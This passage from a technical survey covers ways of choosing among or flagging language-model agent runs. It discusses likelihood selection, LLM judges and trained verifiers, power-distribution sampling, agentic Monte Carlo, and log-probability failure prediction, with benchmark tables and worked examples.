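| Level of selection | single command | whole run | each step |
| Test tasks | 150 | 50 | 134 |
| One sample | 27.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Voting, 10 samples | 28.7% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Likelihood, 5 samples | 28.2% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| Likelihood, 10 samples | 30.0% | 24.6% | 25.2% |

With ten samples, selecting by likelihood beat voting by 1.3 points in Bash, 6.6 in WebShop and 4.7 in ALFWorld. The test sets are small, and the WebShop gain amounts to about three purchases out of 50. In Bash, the standard deviation between repetitions was larger than the gain.

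The WebShop comparison also favours likelihood selection because it could choose among complete purchases, including options such as size and colour, while voting could only pick the product. After the vote, a single further attempt chose the options and often left the defaults in place. In one example, a customer wanted natural-looking hair extensions, and two runs bought the same product, one in the default pink and the other in the correct brown. Voting on products can't distinguish between these runs. The improvement over one sample, from 16.0% to 24.6%, is more useful because it doesn't have this problem.

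Part of the gain in ALFWorld may come from reduced randomness. Wang and colleagues call their one-sample baseline greedy, but according to their appendix it ran at a temperature of 0.7. Selecting by likelihood at each step moves an agent towards its most probable actions, so running the baseline at temperature 0 might have produced almost as large a gain with one sample per step.

They chose the formula for each benchmark on a separate development set. The options were the minimum token probability, the ordinary average of the token probabilities, and the length-normalised product, which ranks runs in the same order as the mean score. The development results come from a single repetition, with Mistral-7B as the agent in ALFWorld.

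| Selection by | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 20.0% | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Minimum token probability | 18.0% | 33.0% | 10.0% |
| Average token probability | 24.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Length-normalised product | 22.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

On WebShop, the only one of the three benchmarks where whole runs were compared, the length-normalised product did worse than voting and half as well as the minimum. Wang and colleagues argue that the minimum suits sequences of actions, which would fit the idea that one bad decision can ruin a run.

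But the ordinary average did nearly as well as the minimum, and it is the least sensitive of the three to a single unlikely token. If nine tokens have a probability of 1 and a tenth has 0.01, the minimum is 0.01, the length-normalised product is 0.63 and the average is 0.90. It would be strange for the most and least sensitive formulas to work and the one in between to fail. With 30 development queries, the minimum, average and product got about ten, nine and five successful purchases, so chance could explain much of the difference. The voting result of 22.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of purchases out of 30, so it may come from a different set of queries.

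The table is therefore poor evidence for preferring the minimum on other agents. It is better evidence that whether likelihood selection appears to work can depend on the formula used.

Wang and colleagues also report that selection did not require good calibration. Across repetitions and sample sizes, calibration error had no significant correlation with the success rate after selection. AUROC had no significant correlation with it on WebShop and a negative correlation on Bash (−0.55). They suggest that this is because calibration metrics don't measure ranking, but AUROC does measure ranking, so this doesn't explain the AUROC results. A more likely explanation is that an AUROC pooled over all tasks mostly reflects how difficult the tasks are.

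With ten samples per Bash task, selecting by the model's stated confidence gave a success rate of 27.6%, compared with 30.0% for selecting by token probabilities. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable, so another small experiment used CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, to score GPT-4's outputs. Selecting by those scores beat voting by up to 4 points on WebShop, or two purchases out of 50. A much weaker model may therefore be able to help choose among a stronger model's runs, but the sample is too small to rely on.

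Another variant adds up each sample's minimum token probability and stops sampling once the total reaches a threshold, so it stops earlier when the agent is more confident. With an average of five to six samples, it reached 30.0% on Bash, 23.3% on WebShop and 23.9% on ALFWorld, close to the results with ten samples.

### Confidence selection on BFCL and SWE-bench Verified

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on a newer model in *Klear-AgentForge*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent based on Qwen3 and compared ways to choose among up to sixteen of its attempts on BFCL v3 and up to eight on SWE-bench Verified. The methods included voting, mean log-probability, the top-*k* confidence of Fu and colleagues, and having the agent itself or a larger Qwen model judge the attempts.

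Top-*k* confidence gave the largest and most stable improvement. With it, the model scored 76.7% on BFCL v3 with sixteen candidates and 45.2% on SWE-bench Verified with eight. The same model scored 71.5% and 39.4% without selection in the paper's main results, so the gains are about 5 and 6 points. The SWE-bench Verified gain amounts to 29 more problems solved out of 500, which is more convincing than the WebShop gain of a handful of purchases.

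These results don't show that a developer who has only the probabilities of the chosen tokens would get the same improvement by picking the most probable run. Top-*k* confidence ignores which tokens the model actually drew. The paper plots mean log-probability as a separate method and describes only confidence as giving stable gains.

BFCL v3 also mixes agent tasks with single function calls, so its overall score only partly measures agent runs. On the multi-turn tasks alone, selecting by confidence in the agent's own tokens reached 52.0%, while selecting by confidence in the environment's feedback tokens reached 49.3%. Confidence in the feedback could be useful because a model that predicts it well may have understood the situation, but feedback can also be predictable for other reasons, such as a repeated error message.

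A language model judge worked fairly well with two candidates but got worse with more, and the larger Qwen judge was not substantially better. All methods stayed well below pass@N. For small models at least, an agent's internal confidence can be a better guide than a judge of similar ability.

*ReThinker* (2026) reports a benefit from using perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, to help choose among answers to scientific questions. Correct answers tended to have lower perplexity, though this could be because easier questions produce both lower perplexity and more correct answers. The paper also tested selection. One round of choosing again with perplexity as a guide raised the number of correct choices from 141 to 148, while a round without it lowered the number. This supports using probability as one input to a selector, but doesn't show how well probability alone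 selects whole agent runs.

### Agreement inside the model

Another method based on internal signals compares the runs with each other and needs no token probabilities. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. The method records which experts were active whenever the agent switched from reasoning to acting, combines them into one set per run, and measures the overlap between every pair of sets. It then picks the run whose set overlaps most with those of its four nearest neighbours.

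Picking the most probable run resembles voting, but it doesn't require two runs to write the same patch. With sixteen runs per SWE-bench Verified problem, it raised the success rates of three models by 2.2 to 2.9 points over a random pick. On the problems where some runs succeeded and others failed, about half of the total, the gains were 4.7 to 5.0 points.

Step count was the only other baseline in that test, so the test doesn't show whether log-probability would have done better or worse. The best step-count rule gained at most 0.8 points on the problems with mixed outcomes, and for one model it lost 3.9 points. Longer runs failed more often for that model overall, but only because harder problems took longer. If the same holds for other coding agents, favoring short runs, as a summed score does, would mostly add noise to the selection.

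Choosing by agreement fails when most runs make the same mistake. In a controlled test on single answers rather than agent runs, the researchers built groups of sixteen answers and varied how many were correct. Agreement did worse than a random pick when fewer than about 40% were correct. A confidence score was most useful then, and could find a lone correct answer more often than chance. The two scores were almost uncorrelated within a problem, so combining them may be worthwhile. For agents, this would matter most on hard tasks that only one or two runs solve.

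### Judges and trained verifiers

The main alternative is to have a model read the runs and assess them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, also use token probabilities, but those of the judge's verdict and not of the agent's run. The judge reads the task and two runs and gives each run a score. Instead of keeping only the most likely score, the method computes the expected score

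$$R = \sum_{g} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the judge's probability for the score token $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is that token's numerical value.

Suppose the judge gives one run a 5 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45, and the other a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. An ordinary judge would report a tie at 5, but the expected scores are 4.55 and 4.9.

Ties are common. In one case, an agent had to speed up a database query. One run checked its faster version against the original on the real database and succeeded. The other tested only on a database it had created, and failed. Over 100 readings, a judge using a five-point scale scored the successful run higher 12 times and gave both runs the same score 88 times. Comparing expected scores instead put the successful run ahead 69 times, and 77 times with a twenty-point scale.

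Given a successful and a failed run at the same Terminal-Bench task, the judge ranked the successful one higher in up to 78.3% of cases. By the formula for two runs, that would close about 57% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. But the runs came from several agent systems, so the judge may have benefited from differences between systems that don't exist among runs by one agent.

The table compares actual selection results with those for agreement between experts.

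| Selector and benchmark | Runs per task | Average single run | Selected run | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 49.2% | 51.4% | 69.8% | 11% |
| Expert agreement, gpt-oss-120B, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 55.4% | 57.8% | 75.8% | 12% |
| Verdict probabilities, three agents, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
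| Verdict probabilities, GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

The judge closed more of the gap but required more computation. In its standard setting, it reads each pair of runs 24 times, eight for each of three criteria, whereas the agent's log-probabilities are already available when the run ends. On SWE-bench Verified, the three candidate runs came from three different models. The best of these models solved 76.8% of the tasks by itself, and selecting among the three runs improved on that by 1.4 points.

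A verifier trained for the purpose can be much smaller. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on annotated failures. Choosing from a fixed set of runs, Scout reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 84.3% and 75.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same runs. Scout's lead was larger on Terminal-Bench, probably because most of its training runs came from command-line tasks. The gain from training therefore depends on having labelled runs of the right kind, as it did for the reward models of Xia and colleagues.

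For agents that search the web, a verifier can also use what the runs found. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) links runs that retrieved the same passage or opened the same document, and trains a small network to score each run's answer using this shared evidence. With sixteen runs per question, the method averaged 78.6% accuracy on three sets of long search tasks, 3.1 points above majority voting. A run's log-probability does not directly show whether another run found evidence against its answer.

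A trained verifier can also get more information from the agent's own computation than token probabilities provide. *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems with single answers, giving a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. Hidden states are the internal numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. With 32 answers per problem, the verifier's picks had an average accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for voting and 46.4% for a random pick.

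A selector that reads the results of actions can still perform poorly. *R2V Agent* (2026) uses fixed rules to score each command in a terminal run, based on the kind of command and the program's output. The average of these scores over a run predicted success with an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as chance. The paper attributes this to step scores reflecting the quality of single commands rather than the outcome of the whole run. Mean log-probability has the same weakness, since a run can consist of sensible commands without fixing the bug.

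Apart from *Klear-AgentForge*, hardly any study has tested log-probability and a judge on the same agent runs, and none seems to have used a frontier model as the agent. Such a test would take little compute, because the 445 graded runs that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* uses come from a released dataset, and an open model could score them by teacher forcing. But the dataset has only 36 mixed tasks, about half the number needed to reliably detect an AUROC of 0.6.

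## Sampling whole sequences in favour of the more probable

The strongest evidence that more probable outputs tend to be better comes from single answers, mostly to mathematics problems. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that makes a model produce its more probable answers even more often, rather than choosing among finished answers. On some benchmarks, this improved scores about as much as reinforcement learning did. Later papers dispute why the method works, and nobody seems to have tried it on agents that act over many steps.

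### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete sequence to an exponent α above 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}.$$

An exponent of 1 gives the model's own distribution. As the exponent grows, the most probable sequence's share of the probability increases. The table shows this effect for three invented questions.

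| Sequences the model might write | Chance of a correct one, exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct at 0.3, seven wrong at 0.1 each | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Six correct at 0.1 each, one wrong at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Two correct at 0.25 each, one wrong at 0.3, twenty wrong at 0.01 each | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On the first question, the model is usually wrong even though the correct answer is its most probable one. With an exponent of 4, the correct answer's weight is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, and the seven wrong answers have a combined weight of 0.0007. Sharpening the distribution helps because the errors are spread over many sequences.

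On the second question, the model can write the correct answer in six ways, each with a weight of 0.0001, while the wrong sequence has a weight of 0.0256. Its accuracy therefore falls from 60% to 2%. The third question combines both effects, so a moderate exponent helps and a larger one hurts.

Agents are often in the second situation, because a goal usually has many valid routes. If a total probability *P* is split equally over *m* routes, their combined weight is $P^\alpha/m^{\alpha-1}$. The search in the shoe example has 24 equivalent word orders, so with exponent 4 the split divides its weight by 24³, or 13,824. Suppose the agent makes this search with total probability 0.6, split equally over the 24 orders, and otherwise presses a button for an unsuitable featured product. After sharpening, it would search about once in 2,700 attempts.

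Runs can also fail in many ways, so splitting doesn't always favour failure. The danger is greatest when one kind of failure is short and standard. In the section on length, run A gave up early and was about 10^17 times as probable as the successful run B. An exponent of 4 would raise that factor to more than 10^69.

Adding up the probabilities of equivalent sequences before applying the exponent avoids the problem. On the second question, the correct answer would then have a probability of 0.84. For an agent, this would mean grouping runs that end in the same result, such as the same purchase or the same final database state.

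### When a larger exponent helps

A simple identity shows what sharpening does to any feature *f* of a sequence, such as its correctness or length. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[f] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(f, \log p\big).$$

This follows from differentiating the average of $f$, which is $\sum f p^\alpha / \sum p^\alpha$, with respect to $\alpha$. The derivative is the average of $f \log p$ minus the product of the averages of $f$ and $\log p$, which is their covariance.

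For success, which is either 1 or 0, the covariance equals

$$s(1-s)\,(\bar{L}_{\text{success}} - \bar{L}_{\text{failure}}),$$

where *s* is the success rate and the two $\bar{L}$ terms are the average log-probabilities of successes and failures at that task. At exponent 1, this is 0.23 on the first invented question and −0.33 on the second. Sharpening therefore depends on a within-task comparison. Zenn and Geiping found almost no within-prompt correlation except on MATH500, which suggests that sharpening should work best there.

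The covariance can change sign as the exponent rises, as it does on the third question. The identity also applies to length, and because longer sequences usually have lower summed log-probabilities, sharpening should shorten a model's outputs.

Tomihari and Sato tested the identity on single answers by assigning artificial rewards to a model's answers to MATH500 problems. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance between the reward and the log-probability. When they used a model with random weights, power sampling raised its mean log-probability from −13.4 to −12.4 per token, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

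### Why a low temperature is not enough

Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but one token at a time. Suppose a model can start with A, which has probability 0.4 and one possible continuation, or with B, which has probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations. The three complete sequences have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so the model starts with B 84% of the time. The power distribution with exponent 4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by twice 0.3⁴, so a sequence drawn from it starts with A 61% of the time.

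Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as a correction to each token's probability:

$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid \text{past}) \propto p(x_t \mid \text{past})^\alpha\, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{\text{continuations}} p(\text{continuation} \mid \text{past}, x_t)^\alpha.$$

In the example, ζ is 1 for A and 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for B. Computing ζ exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length.

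The correction favours tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many less likely ones. Karan and Du argue that this helps in reasoning, where a single plausible but wrong token can leave the model with no good way to continue. For an agent, it can be harmful. The correction favours pressing "buy", which leaves nothing to decide, over opening a product page, which may leave five sensible next actions.

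### Gains without training

Karan and Du sample approximately from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for distributions whose normalising sum is too large to compute. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. The algorithm then picks a random position in the answer so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old version *x* with the new version *x′* with probability

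$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

where *q* is the probability of proposing one version from the other. The *q* terms correct for the fact that some versions come up as proposals more often than others. After ten proposals, the model adds another block, and later rewrites can still reach back to the beginning.

They tested three small models with exponent 4 and compared them with versions trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct.

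| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
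| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low temperature in all nine comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Low temperature is a fairer baseline than ordinary sampling because lowering the temperature takes no extra compute. On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone produced most of each model's gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling improved most over low temperature on HumanEval, which is unexpected given Zenn and Geiping's within-prompt correlations.

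The comparison with reinforcement learning is limited. GRPO did better on MATH500 with both Qwen models, and power sampling did better on programming, which the GRPO models had not trained on. GRPO training lowered Phi's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Under ordinary sampling, the two Qwen models also have the same score as each other on HumanEval, and again on GPQA. This would be a strange coincidence, so their gains over ordinary sampling on those benchmarks may not be accurate.

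Power sampling's outputs stayed varied across repeated attempts. For every *k* above 1, it solved a larger share of MATH500 problems at least once in *k* attempts than GRPO did, and this share converged with the base model's when *k* was large.

The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of 679 tokens. This multiplier grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings it would be about 260 for an agent run of 20,000 tokens. Every rewrite would also require restoring the environment to an earlier state and running new commands from there.

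Ji and colleagues later estimated ζ by generating several short continuations of each likely token, which makes sampling more than ten times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends a population of partial answers in parallel, weights each one, and occasionally replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. The paper reports similar accuracy to Metropolis–Hastings at 7 to 40 times the speed.

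### The theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model could improve by training on its own outputs, even though this can't give it new information. The model may recognise good answers more easily than it can produce them. In their main theory, the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model gives it. Computing this reward is easy, but finding the answer that maximises it is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every model.

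They analyse two ways to train a model to produce its most probable answers directly. The first samples many answers per question, keeps the most probable, and fine-tunes the model on those. This works if the model has enough coverage, meaning it already gives its best answers a reasonable probability. The second uses reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward. It can succeed with less coverage if it includes deliberate exploration.

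Coverage is a serious obstacle for agents. If the most probable answer has a probability of one in a thousand, finding it takes around a thousand samples. Run A, the most probable of the three example runs in the section on length, had a probability of about two in a billion.

The theory concerns how to find probable answers and assumes that they are also good. To check this assumption on single answers, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks. Picking the most probable of the 50 often beat greedy decoding. They also show that one model's correct answers to mathematics problems had higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones. But that comparison pools all the problems, so it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between them.

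Tomihari and Sato connect this theory to the power distribution. When reinforcement learning uses the log-probability as the reward, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, the exact optimum is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. An exponent of 4 therefore corresponds to β = 1/3. The section on computing the score used the same kind of objective to interpret the log-ratio as an implicit reward, but here the reward is not based on whether the task succeeded.

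### Is the power distribution the right target?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that the samplers don't reach the power distribution and work because they behave like a search for probable text. As the exponent rises, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler comes closer to accepting a rewrite only if it is more probable than the current text. In a test of *Power-SMC* with 64 candidates, a handful held nearly all the weight after each stretch of 64 tokens, and the final population descended from six beginnings.

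Karan and Du's reported answer lengths also suggest that their sampler was not close to its target. Exact sharpening of summed log-probabilities should normally favour shorter answers, but their power samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model's ordinary answers.

Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution itself by fine-tuning models to match it, raising the exponent in stages from 1.5 to 4. They compared these models with *Power-SMC* and with simple selection by likelihood. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved with a single final answer.

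| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best of several low-temperature answers, by sum | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best of several low-temperature answers, by mean | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keep and copy the most probable partial answers | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| *Power-SMC* | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
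| Model trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Copying the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens did nearly as well as *Power-SMC*, even though it isn't designed to sample from the right distribution. Matching that distribution more closely helped the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which also rose from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, or about ten more of the 198 questions. It helped Phi no more than copying did.

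The base Qwen model's outputs became very short. This is the same length bias that produced empty translations, and the samplers seem to avoid it only because they don't reach their target distribution. Instruction tuning probably prevented the problem in the other two models by teaching them how long an answer should be.

Tomihari and Sato's results support the simpler explanation. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, one power sample was correct 71.4% of the time. Taking four low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest mean log-probability reached 75.6%, with fewer than half as many generated tokens. This evidence still favours likelihood as a guide to single answers in mathematics, but it casts doubt on the need for the power distribution.

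A newer method, described in *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), gets better results from training, using questions without reference answers. The model writes 16 candidate answers to each question in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model weights the candidates by their probability under its power distribution, and the model trains on them in proportion to those weights.

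At a temperature of 0.25, this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 70.1% to 78.5% on MATH500, and two further training runs reached 79.5% and 81.3%. In a separate test on 250 of the problems, a single answer from the trained model did about as well as running the sampler with 16 candidates on the original model (78.4% against 79.2%). Training Qwen3-8B-Base only on mathematics questions also raised its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 76.5% to 81.9%.

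Starting from the same checkpoint with the same small budget, the method scored 3.8 points higher than GRPO on MATH500, though the difference is less than two standard errors. GRPO had little training signal because every answer got the same reward in 39% of its groups. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method improved on the untrained model by only about 3 points.

The method may have avoided collapse because it departs from the pure power distribution. When a candidate finishes early, the sampler keeps lowering its weight at the average rate of the unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no advantage. The trained models may also have sharpened less than the target exponent of 4 implies, since in a separate experiment with a smaller model, the exponent that best described the change was at most 2.0. Talwar and colleagues likewise found that mild sharpening can be useful. With an exponent of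 1.5, their trained model solved a larger share of problems at least once in many attempts.

### Better single answers, worse votes

Sharpening can make a single answer more likely to be correct while making a vote among several answers less accurate. In the second invented question, the six correct sequences would together win a vote under the model's own distribution, but the wrong one would win after sharpening.

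Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested the effect of favouring more probable responses on single answers in programming, mathematics and physics. They sampled eight answers per problem from each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then compared an equal vote with one that weighted each answer by its probability cubed. The weighted samples estimate the model's power distribution with exponent 4. For programs, they picked the most typical response instead of counting identical answers.

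Weighting the votes by probability did worse than counting them equally in seven of nine settings. The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. Picking one of the model's answers at random was more accurate, at 21.5%.

In one setting, the average share of probability on correct answers rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072 because that wrong answer gained even more. Yang and colleagues also point out that a fixed exponent affects some problems far more than others. Weighting by the cube of the probability triples every gap in log-probability. A gap of 1 then gives the more probable answer about 20 times the weight of the other, while a gap of 10 gives it about 10^13 times the weight, so that one answer decides the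 vote.

Weighting by probability did better against a single answer than against a vote. It beat a single answer in seven of the nine settings, and both exceptions involved Nemotron. The comparison with a single answer is more relevant to agents whose outputs are too varied for voting.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues replace each answer's probability with its rank among the eight and give no extra credit to answers near the top. This method beat the equal vote in five settings, tied in one, and lost by at most one percentage point in the others. Ranks would also be a simple safeguard for agent runs, where summed log-probabilities can differ enormously. They limit how much one very short run can dominate, but they don't correct a wrong ranking.

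### Agentic Monte Carlo

None of the tests of power sampling above involves an agent, and no test on multi-step agents seems to exist. One conceptual difficulty is that some environments include chance events, such as a simulated customer's replies. Sharpening the agent's probabilities over whole runs then also changes how often each reply appears, so runs in which the customer says something easy to answer become more common. A developer can select such runs in a simulation, but an agent can't choose a real customer's replies.

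The closest work on agents uses rewards instead of likelihood. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, aim for the distribution

$$\pi^*(\text{run}) \propto \pi(\text{run})\, e^{r(\text{run})/\beta},$$

where *r* is the total reward from the environment. If *r* were the log-probability of the run, this would be the power distribution again.

Hwang and colleagues give two reasons why exact sampling from this distribution is impossible in practice. Commercial providers generally don't release their models' full log-probabilities. Even with an open model, there are too many possible actions, over too many steps, to sum over all the runs.

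They therefore approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo. First, they collect ordinary runs and train a small model, the value function, to predict how much reward an agent will still earn from a given point. Then they start 15 runs of the same task in parallel. At chosen steps, they update each run's weight according to how much its expected reward has risen or fallen, drop some of the low-weight runs and continue from copies of the high-weight ones. The agent's own model stays unchanged, and the method needs no token probabilities.

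The table compares this with 15 independent runs. In both cases the score is that of the run with the highest actual reward.

| Environment and agent | One run | Best of 15 independent runs | Best of 15 guided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Crafting game, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
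| Crafting game, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

These scores are upper bounds, like pass@N, because the environment's reward determines which run is counted. They show that guidance usually produces at least one better run, but they don't measure how well a developer could identify that run without the reward.

The exception is GPT-5.1 in the crafting game, where guidance lowered the score. Hwang and colleagues suggest that its short, confident and similar runs gave the value function little variety to learn from, so the method sometimes dropped promising runs. Copying a few partial runs also reduces variety, as it does in *Power-SMC*.

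Training the value function was important. When an untrained language model estimated the value of each state, the WebShop score with the Llama agent was 0.556, about the same as for independent runs. Training the value function requires earlier runs with known rewards, while using log-probability does not.

The same set-up could test likelihood directly on agents. The Llama agents are open models, so a developer could replace the value function with the log-probability of each run's actions and leave everything else unchanged. The score would need a correction for runs that finish early, like the one in *Sharpen Without Search*. Without it, the method would tend to copy the agents that gave up first.

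## Flagging runs that are likely to fail

Many agents get only one attempt at each task, so there are no other runs to choose from. Their developers can still use log-probability to decide which runs a person should check, starting with the least probable. A score that mainly reflects task difficulty can help, but there are other ways to estimate difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only properties of the task, before the agent starts, and has an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. A score computed from the run should outperform such a predictor or improve its predictions when the two are combined.

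### Log-probability on tau2-bench

Oh and colleagues tested this use of log-probability in the retail and telecom domains of tau2-bench, which they ran once on each of 114 tasks per domain. In retail, the agent cancels, changes and returns orders. In telecom, it helps customers fix problems with phone service, mobile data and picture messages. The agent was either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5, and Kimi-K2.5 always simulated the customer.

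They averaged log-probabilities within each turn and then across turns, so a ten-token tool call counted as much as a long message. They averaged entropy the same way, computing it from the five most likely tokens at each position. For stated confidence, they asked the agent at every turn for the probability that its current response or action was correct, and averaged the answers. The agents ran at temperature 0, so no low score came from randomly sampling an unlikely token.

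The table gives the AUROC of each measure. The numbers of failures follow from the success rates.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Failed runs | Log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 56 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 55 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 63 | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 4 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

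The highest AUROC for log-probability, 0.645, is also the least reliable, because it was calculated from only four failures. With so few failures, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard error of about 0.15, compared with 0.05 in the other three rows, so 0.645 is within one standard error of chance (0.5).

Log-probability had a statistically significant rank correlation with the outcome only for GPT-4.1 on telecom (0.21), and stated confidence had a higher correlation there (0.33). For Kimi-K2.5 on retail, which had 63 failures, log-probability was no better than chance. Mammen and colleagues found similar results on interactive coding tasks.

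Oh and colleagues also plotted average uncertainty over the course of the runs, after rescaling all runs to the same length. The curves for successful and failed runs overlapped too much to separate the two groups, either partway through or at the end. In telecom, uncertainty fell faster in the failed runs than in the successful ones during the later part, so someone monitoring for rising uncertainty would have concluded that the failed runs were going well.

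### Why uncertain runs succeed and confident runs fail

Suppose a customer has bought two pairs of headphones in separate orders and wants to return one. One agent asks which pair the customer means. Another wrongly assumes it is the newer pair. The table gives invented values for the average negative log-probability per token in each turn, so higher values mean more uncertainty.

| Agent that asks | Uncertainty | Agent that guesses | Uncertainty |
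|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an email address | 0.10 | Asks for an email address | 0.10 |
| Looks up the account | 0.02 | Looks up the account | 0.02 |
| Asks which pair to return | 0.40 | Opens the newer order | 0.02 |
| Opens the order the customer names | 0.02 | Returns the headphones | 0.02 |
| Returns the headphones | 0.02 | Confirms the return | 0.06 |
| Confirms the return | 0.06 | | |
| Average | 0.10 | Average | 0.04 |

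The successful run has more than twice the average uncertainty of the failed one, so a reviewer who starts with the least probable runs would reach the successful run first. The wrong guess hardly affects the average because it depends on a single token in the order number, to which the model gave a probability of 0.7. That token's negative log-probability is 0.36, which adds only about 0.02 to the average over a twenty-token call. The minimum score might not help either, since a freely worded question probably contains tokens with probabilities below 0.7.

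The question scores badly because the agent had many equally good options, as with the search in the shoe example. It could have worded the question differently or done something else, such as listing both orders. But the question is also the most useful step in the run. Oh and colleagues argue that a good agent reduces its uncertainty by asking questions and looking things up, whereas the usual scores penalize every uncertain step. They note that when a customer leaves something out, an agent that works out the answer by itself often appears more confident, but one that asks tends to earn a higher reward.

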